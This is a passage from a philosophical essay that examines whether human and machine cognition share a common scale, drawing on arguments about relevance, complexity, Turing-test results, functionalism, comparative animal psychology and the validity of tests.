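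People often act against this standard, as Jaeger acknowledges in a footnote. He explains self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring, relatives or other members of the species, and treats suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort because it goes against an innate instinct to survive. But a hunger striker's goal is as much her own as her earlier wish for breakfast. If "own goals" include hers, then helping someone stay alive can't be what makes a goal their own. Her goal might be her own because she adopted it for reasons and could give it up for better ones, an explanation that doesn't involve her metabolism.

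Whether a goal is one's own also seems to be a matter of degree. An accountant who works towards a client's goals is still thinking. Jaeger grants that programs can have some autonomy, such as choosing between tasks without a person stepping in, but says that their goals "ultimately" come from a person outside. The word "ultimately" makes this a very demanding test, because human goals can also be traced back to upbringing, culture and natural selection, none of which anyone chose. Jaeger can answer that natural selection isn't an agent with purposes of its own, and that organisms benefit from their own survival while a program's success benefits its user. Who benefits is a real difference, but it doesn't obviously determine whether a program is thinking.

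#### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger bases the claim about relevance on a distinction between small and large worlds that the statistician Leonard Savage made in 1954. Chess is a small world because, despite its vast number of positions, the rules determine which moves are legal in each one. An animal in a forest is in a large world, where signals are scarce, ambiguous or misleading and nothing shows which ones matter. John Vervaeke, a psychologist and one of Jaeger's co-authors, calls the process of picking out what matters in a large world, and so turning an ill-defined situation into a defined problem, "relevance realization".

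Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture this ability to recognize what is relevant, for three main reasons. Nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant. Relevant things have no common property that a rule could look for. And treating relevance as a search problem leads to an infinite regress, because deciding where to search is itself a search problem that needs its own limits, and so on. They compare the result to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove.

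The comparison with Gödel is only an analogy. It suggests that every formal model of an organism will leave something out, but not that the missing part is the part that matters for thinking. The regress also applies equally to organisms. An animal that had to work out what was relevant by reasoning would never finish either, so something other than reasoning must end the process.

In a bacterium, the regress ends with an inherited response to sugar. Jaeger and colleagues call such responses evolved habits and say that a bacterium can't learn new ones in its lifetime, because only natural selection can supply them. So the bacterium also starts with a problem framed for it, in this case by its ancestors' successes and failures. A frame supplied by programmers would end the regress in the same way. They reply that giving an algorithm several frames, with rules for choosing between them, only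 gives it one larger frame, whereas evolution can produce frames that nobody could have listed beforehand. But evolution does this in a lineage over many generations, and P2 is about the cognition of an individual.

#### Problems defined by someone else

The claim that algorithms work only on defined problems is clearly true of a chess program. Jaeger says a language model's defined task is to find correlations in very large collections of text and use them to complete phrases. This fairly describes what developers train a model to do, but not how people use it. A person may ask a vague question. The quality of the answer then depends on which facts the model treats as important, and someone can judge that choice.

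In *Agency and the Cyborg Myth*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, Jaeger says that his argument isn't empirical. He thinks machines with the present design can't determine what is relevant, because their designers and training data have already determined it. If he is right, no task result, however good, could refute his claim. But the claim also doesn't predict how well a machine will perform, which is what "human-level" refers to.

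#### A theorem that feeds nobody

The last premise, that cognition requires relevance and goals of one's own, is hard to reconcile with pure mathematics. Proving a theorem about prime numbers seems to serve no bodily need, and the proof's validity does not depend on its author's bodily state. Jaeger himself lists long mathematical proofs, chess and complicated scheduling among the tasks where algorithms outperform people.

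He can make this concession because his definition of general intelligence, taken from the computer scientist Herbert Roitblat, has seven parts. He thinks that reasoning and problem solving can be formalised, and that learning can be partly formalised. The other four parts are using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and creating new ways of representing what one knows. A defender of P2 can therefore say that real mathematics begins earlier, when someone decides that a question about primes is worth years of work. That decision draws on curiosity, ambition and taste, which may well have roots in the life of a social animal.

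This is a good account of mathematics as a career. But a student who proves an assigned theorem in an exam hasn't chosen the problem and may care only about passing, and nobody would say she isn't thinking. The premise is plausible for cognition as a whole, because a being that never set a goal or noticed what mattered would be missing a great deal, but it's much less plausible as a requirement for every piece of cognition.

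### A thermostat, a bacterium and a patient

Both readings of P2 can also be tested on cases.

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It regulates temperature and, in a thin sense, has a goal. But a person chose the setting, a cold room doesn't harm the thermostat, and the thermostat doesn't make or repair its own parts. The strong reading can therefore explain why it seems wrong to say that a thermostat thinks. A simpler explanation is that a thermostat can do only one thing and learns nothing, so the example doesn't show that thinking requires life.

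Unlike a thermostat, a bacterium makes itself, regulates itself and has something to lose. Writers who hold that all life is cognitive in a basic way would say that it already has a simple mind. Jaeger and colleagues disagree, because they reserve cognition for agents that can be mistaken about the world. A bacterium can swim up a sugar gradient and find poison at the top, but they think it is too simple to have been wrong about anything. A cognitive animal can have a mistaken model of its situation and correct it through experience.

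On their account, being alive isn't enough for cognition. This is compatible with the strong reading, which is only that life is necessary. But they also require the ability to form a model of the world, be wrong and revise the model, and they describe this ability without mentioning metabolism. Their definition involves life only because they have already restricted the word "agent" to living things.

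The hardest case for the strong reading is a patient whose lungs and kidneys have failed. A ventilator breathes for her, a dialysis machine cleans her blood and a tube delivers her food. She can't move, but she can follow an argument and find mistakes in it. Her thinking is as good as before, even though machines and nurses now do much of the work of keeping her alive.

The patient's case is compatible with the strong reading. Her cells still make and repair themselves, and if they stopped, so would her thoughts. Her brain still regulates her hormones and body temperature, and her need for outside help is not unusual in itself, since every organism needs energy and matter from its surroundings. But the case does rule out simply equating cognition with self-maintenance, because she can hand over much of her self-maintenance without losing any cognition. At most, cognition needs some minimum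 of self-maintenance, above which the two can vary independently.

A philosopher may want to go further and replace the patient's neurons, one at a time, with devices that do the same job. Jaeger (2026) rejects this thought experiment in his essay *The Cyborg Myth*. He told Brain Inspired that it assumes someone can write a complete list of what a neuron contributes to the brain. He thinks no such list is possible, because a neuron is a living cell whose contribution depends on its history and surroundings, and it may do something nobody expected. He accepts that someone with a few neurons replaced would remain the same person, at least for a while. He is fairly sure that the replacements would start to fail at some point, but says only experiment could show when.

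This is a serious reason to doubt that the replacement would work, but it doesn't support the strong reading. If the devices failed because they left out something that neurons do, the missing activity is what mattered, and a better device might supply it. Jaeger also points out that the devices couldn't maintain themselves, so their owner would need to have her brain repaired from time to time. But dialysis patients also depend on regular clinic visits, and nobody takes that as evidence that they have stopped thinking.

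### Which reading the argument needs

The weak reading is well supported, and allostasis makes it a substantive claim. It explains why people think about the things they do, and may explain why they are good at some tasks and bad at others. But it doesn't support P4, because horses are also alive and Watt could still compare them with engines.

The incommensurability argument therefore depends on the strong reading, on which the cognition of people and machines can't be compared. But the evidence for that reading depends heavily on how people choose to use the word "cognition". *Cognition spaces* (2026) starts from a broad definition and treats natural, artificial and hybrid cognition together. It considers which kinds of mind are possible and which of them engineers might build although evolution never has. Jaeger accepts such definitions. He says on Brain Inspired that he constructs concepts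 to suit his purpose, which is to understand how living beings differ from machines. He says an AI researcher who judges by outward behaviour alone is entitled to that definition too, provided everyone remembers that the word came from the life sciences. He adds that if intelligence is only problem solving, current AI shows plenty of it.

He also accepts that someone might one day build a device with its own judgement, using a radically different design from today's computers. For him, the decisive features are self-maintenance and the goals that come with it, which only living things are known to have. Whether a machine could acquire these features is a separate question from whether cognition requires them.

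The strong reading implies that "human-level" refers to no point on a scale only if the term means an amount of cognition, as it does in Chalmers's definitions. If "human-level" means success on stated tasks, people and machines can still be compared even if the strong reading is correct, for example by how many theorems they prove or how many tax returns they complete correctly.

Jaeger's own comparisons show how hard it is to hold P4 consistently. He writes that algorithms may outperform people at learning, inference and problem solving in well-defined situations, but "cannot compete with us" where the work calls for common sense, choosing goals or handling ambiguity. This is a capability profile. If people and machines were noncomparable in common sense, it would be wrong to say that machines do worse at it.

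## Whether a machine could have what organisms have

Some authors argue that machines will never match people because of what is special about living brains. That claim relies on P1, the premise that people and machines share a scale. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) define AGI as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. They also hold that nobody will ever build a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow. Their claims place crows, people and machines on one scale, with machines at the bottom.

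Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, think the human level is real and that machines can't reach it. If they are right, C is false. An author who denies that overall cognition has a scale could still consistently make pessimistic predictions, either by arguing that there is no human level and that machines couldn't reach it if there were one, or by predicting that machines will fail at a particular task.

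### The argument from complexity

Slightly simplified, their argument has five premises:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
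5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible and compare it to a perpetual-motion machine. They distinguish what present technology can't do, what the laws of physics forbid and what mathematics rules out, and they place AGI mainly in the last group. Their example of a mathematical limit is that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop (the halting problem).

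A complex system, in their sense, has several features that prevent us from predicting its behaviour. For instance, averaging over that behaviour loses information, and what the system does next depends on more than its latest state. What comes next in a conversation also depends on more than the last sentence, since a speaker may realise that the other person misunderstood a remark from ten minutes ago and go back to correct it.

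Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had already named three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse convincingly. They argued that no known type of mathematical model fits dialogue, that conversations vary too much for anyone to collect enough examples, and that the words leave out much of what people mean. To illustrate the third, they mention a linguist who tried to spell out everything implicit in the question "Go anywhere today?" and hadn't finished after 15 lines.

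The same paper concedes at the end that any entity could evolve to hold convincing conversations if it had real intentions and an ability to change itself comparable to the genetic changes in the human lineage over some 3 million years. It wouldn't need human DNA or neurons. The paper therefore describes an obstacle to engineering a mind, but leaves open what a mind could be made of.

### Rapaport's reply

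In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, says the fourth premise could mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. The conclusion requires the second claim, but most of the evidence supports the first. Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of model. But they think a model of complex systems would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had reason to rule it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that they offer no proof like the one showing that the halting problem is unsolvable.

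He also rejects the second premise. People differ in intelligence, so human level is a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. It can do so by any method, just as engineers built aircraft without understanding feathers. The machine doesn't have to be perfect, since people also act on incomplete knowledge. Self-driving cars, for example, would be good enough if they had fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

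Landgrebe and Smith answered that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. They think nobody knows how to emulate the brain at any level of exactness, because mathematics captures only regularities. They add that even the blood supplying the neurons flows turbulently. But weather forecasters model turbulent air, and their forecasts are useful several days ahead. The answer also does little to support the second premise, since Landgrebe and Smith accept that a program can beat people at the board game Go, and its engineers didn't need a model of a Go player's brain.

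They can reply that Go has fixed rules, whereas life keeps producing new situations. The second premise then becomes a prediction that machines that don't emulate brains will do badly where there are no fixed rules. Conversation, which they chose themselves, is a fair test of that prediction.

### Bodies, chairs and coconuts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a related prediction in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). At the time, most AI programs manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, and Dreyfus argued that this approach would fail because skilled people don't work that way. They see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life. He pointed out that a chair would not be something to sit on if human knees bent backwards like a flamingo's. In a new edition in 1992, he extended the argument to neural networks, which learn from examples. He thought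 a network could generalise as people do only if it had human needs and emotions, and a body that could be injured.

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman base a similar argument on affordances, the possibilities for action that an animal's surroundings offer it. They argue that nobody can list an object's uses in advance. An engine block holds pistons, but it can also serve as a paperweight, and its corners can crack a coconut. No one could deduce those other uses from the first. They conclude that an algorithm is limited to the properties and actions its designers have given it, while an organism can discover new uses that serve its own goals.

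A program might still be able to produce new entries even if no complete list exists. There is no complete list of English sentences either, but a finite vocabulary and grammar can generate any number of them. Roli and his co-authors can reply that everything the program produces still belongs to a space of possibilities that someone else defined. But if that space is large enough, the restriction may never affect how well the program performs.

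### How the predictions about dialogue turned out

Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper offers a usable standard for AGI, which is that a machine must be able to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the person having to make special efforts because they are talking to a machine. In their book, they predicted that machines would continue to fail, for example by answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question.

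In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators message a person and a machine at the same time and then pick out the person. With suitable prompts, three AI systems were picked as the person at least half the time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, nearly 500 people took part, and the chats lasted five minutes, or 15 in a repeat study. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character, and 36 per cent of the time when it wasn't.

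In some other tests, judges identified the machine more often than not. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit for a test of the older GPT-4, and only one participant mistook it for a person. Temtsin suspects that short conversations explain the earlier passes. But *Who are you?* (2026) describes an experiment in which over 1.5 million players had chats of only two minutes, and even then they identified the machine in 60 per cent of the games against one.

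Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish without a short time limit and let the model write its own instructions instead of giving it a researcher-written character. They expected the model to fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes but contained only about five questions each on average. At the end, 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. The sample is small enough that this result is also compatible with judges being right about two times in three.

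The Finnish judges' reasons also bear on Dreyfus's claim. Judges who relied on slang or grammar were wrong more often than right. In the 14 rounds where judges looked for signs of a body and physical surroundings, they did no better than chance. An earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, supports that claim more strongly. The model's slang and facts were correct, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were unconvincing.

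Together these results refute the claim that no machine can be trained to converse convincingly. Either dialogue can be modelled well enough, or a machine can converse without such a model. In both cases, Landgrebe and Smith were wrong to infer from the brain's complexity that machines could not do this. Dreyfus was largely right about programs built from explicit rules, but his requirement that a neural network have a human body looks wrong for conversation. It may still be right for physical work, which typed tests don't measure.

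Landgrebe and Smith keep their core claim in the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), and the list of changes to *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) includes extending that claim to large language models. They maintain that ChatGPT computes likely sequences of symbols and understands nothing. They also say that chatbots can't sustain a conversation that meets a person's more demanding psychological needs. The second claim is another prediction about performance, which researchers can test. The first is about what produces the performance, and is relevant to their own definition of AGI only if computing without understanding makes the machine cope less well.

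Although the prediction failed, nobody has shown that machines can handle every conversation people can, or look after small children in a playground. The tests also do not establish whether a machine understands what it writes. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) describes the philosopher John Searle's imaginary computer, which convinces a Chinese speaker that it knows Chinese. Searle argued that it would only be following rules for handling symbols.

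Passing the test doesn't prove human-level performance either. The machines in the San Diego experiments passed partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and Benjamin Bergen, one of the researchers, told the university that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

### Simulating digestion and simulating arithmetic

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, which would allow organisms and machines to have the same kinds of mental state. On this view, pain is a state that is typically caused by injury and leads to distress and attempts to make it stop. An octopus could be in pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours, and so could a machine with a state that played the same role.

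This rules out requiring a particular material but leaves open which roles matter. A functionalist could hold that hunger must track a real shortage of energy in the body that feels it, and even that all thinking depends on such needs. The strong reading of P2 would then be a version of functionalism. Most functionalists describe reasoning and memory without mentioning metabolism, but they need a reason for leaving it out.

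Searle also argued that a simulation is not the thing it simulates. A computer model of a stomach digesting pizza doesn't digest any pizza, and he saw no reason to expect more from a model of the mind. But some simulations do what they simulate. A program that imitates a clerk adding a column of figures finds the total. Rapaport thinks simulations of cognition are often of this kind, because cognition works on information.

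Whether describing or computing a process amounts to carrying it out depends on what counts as success. Digestion succeeds when it breaks down food, which no description can do. Addition succeeds when it gives the right total, whether a clerk uses a pencil or a computer. Proving theorems and planning routes resemble addition, because a correct proof or a good route is just as useful whoever finds it. Hunger is more like digestion, since part of its function is to keep a body fed. Understanding is harder to classify. People can check an explanation as they would a sum, but many think that understanding also involves an experience of grasping the point.

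Searle would not accept even the example of addition. He held that a machine computes only because people interpret its physical states as numbers. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and compare computation to money, since a dollar bill would be a piece of paper without observers. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't support P4. Although a dollar's value depends on people, two dollars are worth more than one, and people can compare the prices of a loaf of bread and a haircut. Similarly, even if a machine's answers count as answers only because people read them, people can still grade them.

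### Robots with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose giving machines needs by building robots that have to keep their internal conditions within a range in which they can go on working. Soft materials with embedded sensors would make such a robot vulnerable and let it register damage. It could then judge events by their effect on its own condition, which Man and Damasio think could give it an equivalent of feeling.

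The proposed robot would do more than a thermostat, because it would regulate the state on which its own operation depends. It would not be autopoietic, because a factory would still make its parts. Engineers would also choose which conditions it had to maintain, though a bacterium doesn't choose its needs either. Someone who thinks that goals require vulnerability could accept that the robot has goals, but someone who thinks they require self-manufacture could not.

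A controlled comparison would show whether needs affect performance. Engineers could build two robots with the same sensors, computing power and training, and make only one depend on regulating its internal state. If that robot became better at noticing what matters in unfamiliar places, this would support the idea that vulnerability helps cognition. If the two did equally well, needs would be unnecessary for human-level performance on those tasks, though they might still matter for feeling.

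### One description for cells and machines

The biologist Michael Levin has suggested a measure that could apply to both organisms and machines. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he defines a system's cognitive light cone as the extent in space and time of the largest goals it can pursue. A bacterium's goals cover its immediate surroundings and the next few minutes. A dog's goals extend further, and a person may work toward a result on the other side of the world that she won't live to see.

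Metres and years apply to any system, so cones seem to offer the common unit that P4 rules out, but measuring a cone requires first deciding which goals the system has. Software that manages a pension fund, for example, plans for payments fifty years away. Its cone extends much further into the future than a dog's if those payments are its own goal, but it may have no cone at all if the goal belongs to the fund's managers. Levin would decide such cases by asking which description best helps people predict and control the system, while Jaeger would ask who benefits. A large cone also doesn't imply much ability, since a person can have a goal for the next century without knowing how to achieve it.

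The free-energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston is more general still. It describes anything that persists as a distinct thing in a changing environment as if it were keeping its sensory states unsurprising. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability that the system's model gives it. If a fish's model gives being in water a probability of 0.9 and being in air 0.01, the surprises are about 0.1 and 4.6. A system usually can't calculate surprise directly, so it reduces a related quantity:

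free energy = surprise + error in the system's estimate of what caused the observation

The error term is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise, and reducing free energy limits how high surprise can be. The system can reduce free energy by improving its estimate (perception) or by changing what it observes (action). For example, a stranded fish can reduce surprise by flopping back into the water.

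Critics object that the description applies to too many things. In *The Markov Blankets of Life* (2018), Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues themselves accept that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam satisfy a basic form of it. They reserve a richer form for systems that choose between actions by their expected consequences. This extra condition, rather than the general principle, separates organisms from clocks.

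Free energy doesn't rank minds either. Each system's surprise depends on its own model, so a simple creature that expects darkness and stays in a dark room can have lower surprise than a scientist in a laboratory. Although Friston's free energy has the same unit for both, it doesn't measure how well either thinks. Levin's and Friston's ideas therefore weaken the claim that organisms and machines have nothing in common, but they don't supply a scale of intelligence.

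### A brain in software

A whole-brain emulation would be a program that reproduced the activity of a particular person's brain in enough detail to behave as she does. Nobody has built one for a human. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can, and Rapaport replies that emulating brains was never the main goal of AI. Emulation is still a useful test case because it separates what a mind does from what sustains it.

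Suppose an engineer called Ana and an emulation of her brain sit the same exam, write the same answers and each score 60. On the task-based definition, the emulation is as good as Ana at what the exam covers. A functionalist would probably add that it thinks, provided it copies the functional roles that matter. On the strong reading of P2, it doesn't think, because it has no life to maintain.

Adding a simulated body wouldn't settle the disagreement. The program could calculate a falling blood-sugar level and make the emulated Ana look for a simulated lunch. Defenders of the strong reading would say that this lunch nourishes nothing, just as Searle's simulated stomach digests nothing. Functionalists would reply that the simulated sugar does for the emulation what real sugar does for Ana. Their dispute doesn't change either exam score. To defend P4 here, someone would have to say that two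 identical exam papers can't be compared because only one has a living author.

### Consciousness and moral status

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness, rather than intelligence, probably depends on our nature as living organisms, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. His case draws on the brain's regulation of the body, which he links to the most basic experiences of being alive. He also warns that people expect intelligence and consciousness to go together because they do in humans.

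Seth's view is compatible with human-level machines, since an emulation of Ana might pass all her exams and experience nothing if he is right. If he is wrong, a machine might be conscious and still fail the exams. His position is more cautious than the strong reading of P2, because he treats the link between life and consciousness as a serious possibility rather than a matter of definition.

This matters for moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. Many philosophers base moral status on the capacity to feel. A high test score is not necessary for moral status, because a newborn baby would fail almost any test of general intelligence, yet people rightly care about its pain. Nor is a high score sufficient, because a pocket calculator has no moral status, however good it is at arithmetic.

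On some views, test results could still be evidence of moral status or consciousness. If moral status depends on the ability to act for reasons, success at weighing reasons and revising plans would be relevant. A functionalist might also think success makes consciousness more likely, if the task required the same internal processes that accompany consciousness in people. Fluent talk about feelings is weaker evidence, because a model trained on human writing would produce it whether or not it felt anything. If Seth is right about the role of the living body, a clumsy robot of the kind Man and Damasio propose could have a better claim to moral concern than a language model that scores higher on every test.

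## What the same test score shows about different minds

People judge machines by tasks that someone else has set (P3), but they judge laboratory animals the same way, for example by putting rats in mazes. Comparative psychologists, who study how species differ in learning and behaviour, have spent more than a century working out what such scores show. They compare only living things, so the difficulties they have met can't come from the difference between organisms and machines.

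### The ladder of species

In the 1960s the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman gave the same two kinds of problem to fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys. In reversal learning, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and the experimenter then repeatedly switches the food from one option to the other. The rats made fewer mistakes on later switches, but the fish did not improve. In probability learning, one option pays off on, say, 70 per cent of trials and the other on 30 per cent. Rats came close to always choosing the better option, which is right 70 per cent of the time. Fish divided their choices in proportion to the payoffs, which is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

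Turtles behaved like rats when the options differed in position and like fish when the options differed in appearance. Pigeons behaved like fish only in the visual version of probability learning. Bitterman concluded that, as one goes up the "phyletic scale" from fish to monkeys, new ways of learning appear earlier in spatial problems than in visual ones.

In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell denied that living animals have places on any such scale. They traced the idea to the *scala naturae*, a ladder of beings that goes back to Aristotle and doesn't fit Darwin's theory of evolution. The psychologist Russ Dewey explains in his online textbook that cats did not descend from rats, or humans from chimpanzees. All these lineages have been evolving separately for millions of years, so putting rat, cat, monkey and human in a line wrongly suggests that a slightly cleverer rat would think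 like a cat.

This objection about ancestry rules out treating a goldfish as a record of how our ancestors thought, but it doesn't change the fact that Bitterman's rats made fewer mistakes than his fish. We would still need a reason to combine these scores into a position on one ladder. Gary Greenberg defended a modified ladder based on "integrative levels", an idea from the animal psychologist T. C. Schneirla, and discussed complexity as a sign of evolutionary progress. But complexity is different from success at a task and would need its own measure.

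### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the British psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed decades of such experiments and concluded that none had shown a difference in intellect, in degree or in kind, among non-human vertebrates. He proposed equal intellect as the null hypothesis, the assumption researchers keep until evidence refutes it. He made an exception for humans because they have language.

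His main argument was that an animal can fail for reasons unrelated to intellect. A fish may see the test objects poorly, care little about the reward or find the required movement awkward. Nobody knows how to make a fish and a rat equally hungry, so Bitterman had suggested testing the fish at several levels of hunger. If fish fail at every level tested, hunger isn't the explanation. The experimenter then has to do the same for every other condition that might matter. Bitterman's group later found training conditions under which goldfish did improve from one reversal to the next.

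Macphail's reasoning helps prevent unfair verdicts on animals, but it can also be used to protect his hypothesis from evidence. However many conditions an experimenter varies, a defender can think of another. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none. It is fair to ask anyone who blames an animal's failure on hunger or eyesight to say what change would let it succeed, so that someone can try it.

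### A general factor in animals

Another way to look for a common scale is to see whether different abilities go together. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians summarise this pattern with a general factor, or *g*, a single number for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the variance, or spread, in everyone's scores. *A Modular Mind?* estimates that *g* accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance in people, and cites some studies of mice that found 23 to 44 per cent.

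Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence for a general factor of intelligence in animals. Some of it comes from testing many members of one species on a range of tasks. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, did this with cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, and found a general factor that accounted for a small part of the variance in each task. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* cites reports of a general factor in other animals, including dogs and some birds. It adds that the mechanisms behind the factor may differ between species, since animals may rely more on learned associations and people more on rules.

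Other studies compare whole species. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species, and corrected for how much each species had been studied. A single factor accounted for about 65 per cent of the variance between species. But *A Modular Mind?* reanalysed test results from individual animals of seven primate species, and found that species and type of task both helped explain the scores, while differences between individuals explained little.

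Burkart and colleagues concluded that the evidence is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still have to establish that this is what the factor measures. Critics doubted that researchers could establish this. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, replied that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait that an animal has. Arden and Zietsch (2017) stated their objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

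A small example supports the critics. Suppose one test depends on eyesight and memory, a second on memory and attention, and a third on attention and eyesight. Every pair of tests shares one ability, but no ability affects all three. If the abilities are independent and count equally, each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5 (on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). A general factor then accounts for two-thirds of the variance, although nothing in the animals corresponds to it.

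Even if each species has a real general ability, that wouldn't let us rank the species, because a factor found among mice only compares mice with one another. The factor found across primates does rank species, but it is based partly on behaviour that requires hands. Dolphins have no hands, so extending the factor to them would raise Macphail's problem of bodies again.

### Comparisons that survived

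In *It's just evolution*, Brodbeck and Brodbeck (2015) describe how Hodos and Campbell and several later writers criticised comparisons made for their own sake, such as checking whether rats and pigeons show the same patterns of behaviour. Comparisons have been more successful when researchers chose a particular ability and had a reason to expect a difference.

Clark's nutcracker, an American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and lives on them through the winter. In 1995 Deborah Olson, Alan Kamil and their colleagues tested nutcrackers and three species of jay that also store food. Each bird saw a location or a colour on a screen and, after a delay, had to peck at the alternative it had not just seen. Nutcrackers outperformed the jays at remembering locations, but not colours. Greater hunger or better aim should have helped them with both, so the results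 are good evidence that the species differ in spatial memory, but not that one is more intelligent than another.

### Clever Hans

Macphail worried about failures that hide an ability, but a success can also mislead. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten gave sums to his horse Hans, who tapped out the answers with a hoof. A committee of experts found no trickery.

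The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then asked Hans questions that nobody present knew the answer to. In one version, two people each whispered a number to the horse without hearing the other's, and Hans had to add them. He nearly always failed, and he also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people, without realizing it, leaned forward slightly when Hans began tapping and straightened up when he reached the right number.

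Hans earned his original score by reading people's posture, which he did remarkably well. The mistake was to treat the score as a measure of arithmetic. Pfungst exposed this mistake by having people who didn't know the answers question Hans, a change that would not affect anyone who can add.

George (2017), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, describes a similar check on a machine. Researchers had reported that a program, the deep Q-network, played Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, at human level. George found that even a change in screen brightness badly damaged the program's play, though it didn't affect people at all. He called "human-level performance", as researchers then used the phrase, meaningless. That goes too far, since the program did match people at the original game. It had not reached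 human level at Breakout on screens of varying brightness, which is a different task even though people would hardly notice the difference.

### One question, two ways to answer it

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Denny Borsboom and colleagues define this as requiring that the property exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. The arithmetic test given to the horse Clever Hans failed the second condition, because his answers depended on the questioner's posture rather than on any ability to add.

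Recall can undermine a test for language models in the same way. In one problem from a set of school mathematics questions, a family has 180 children, with boys and girls in the ratio 5 to 7. The boys share $3,900 equally, and the task is to find how much each boy receives. A person who hasn't seen the problem before has to work out that there are 75 boys, which is 5/12 of 180, and then divide 3,900 by 75 to get 52. If a model's training text included the question and its answer, the model could reply "52" without doing either step. Changing the number of children to 240 makes the answer 39, which a model that only remembered the original wouldn't give.

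Measurement invariance is the requirement that a test work in the same way for different groups. In symbols:

*P*(score | ability, group) = *P*(score | ability)

A test question is invariant if, once a test-taker's ability is known, their group gives no further information about how they are likely to score. Suppose people with a certain reasoning ability answer a question about a family correctly half the time, while models with the same ability get it right 95 per cent of the time because they have seen it before. The question then isn't invariant, and the models' higher score isn't evidence of better reasoning.

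*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that few people who give human tests to language models check for invariance, meaning whether a test measures the same thing in models as in people. It compares the results to readings from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

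One paper tested a statement from a personality questionnaire, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. A statement's loading measures how closely the answers follow a trait, and its square is the share of the variance in the answers that the trait explains. In a sample of 470 people the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36 per cent of the variance. In 100 runs of OpenAI's GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variance. However, running one model 100 times is more like interviewing one person 100 times than interviewing 100 people, and the paper acknowledges that treating a model as a population is disputable. The result shows that the questionnaire doesn't work on repeated runs of GPT-4 as it does on people, but it can't show whether different models have stable differences in personality.

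Other studies of personality tests and surveys support this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested models as stand-ins for survey respondents. The typical correlation between one answer and another was 0.36 for text-generating models and 0.22 for 263 people, so the models' answers were more uniform.

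### Are the same questions hard?

Personality questions have no right answers, so these results can't be carried over to tests of ability without further evidence. Some of that evidence comes from comparing which questions are hard for people and which are hard for models. If a test measures the same ability in both, questions that are hard for people should also be hard for models.

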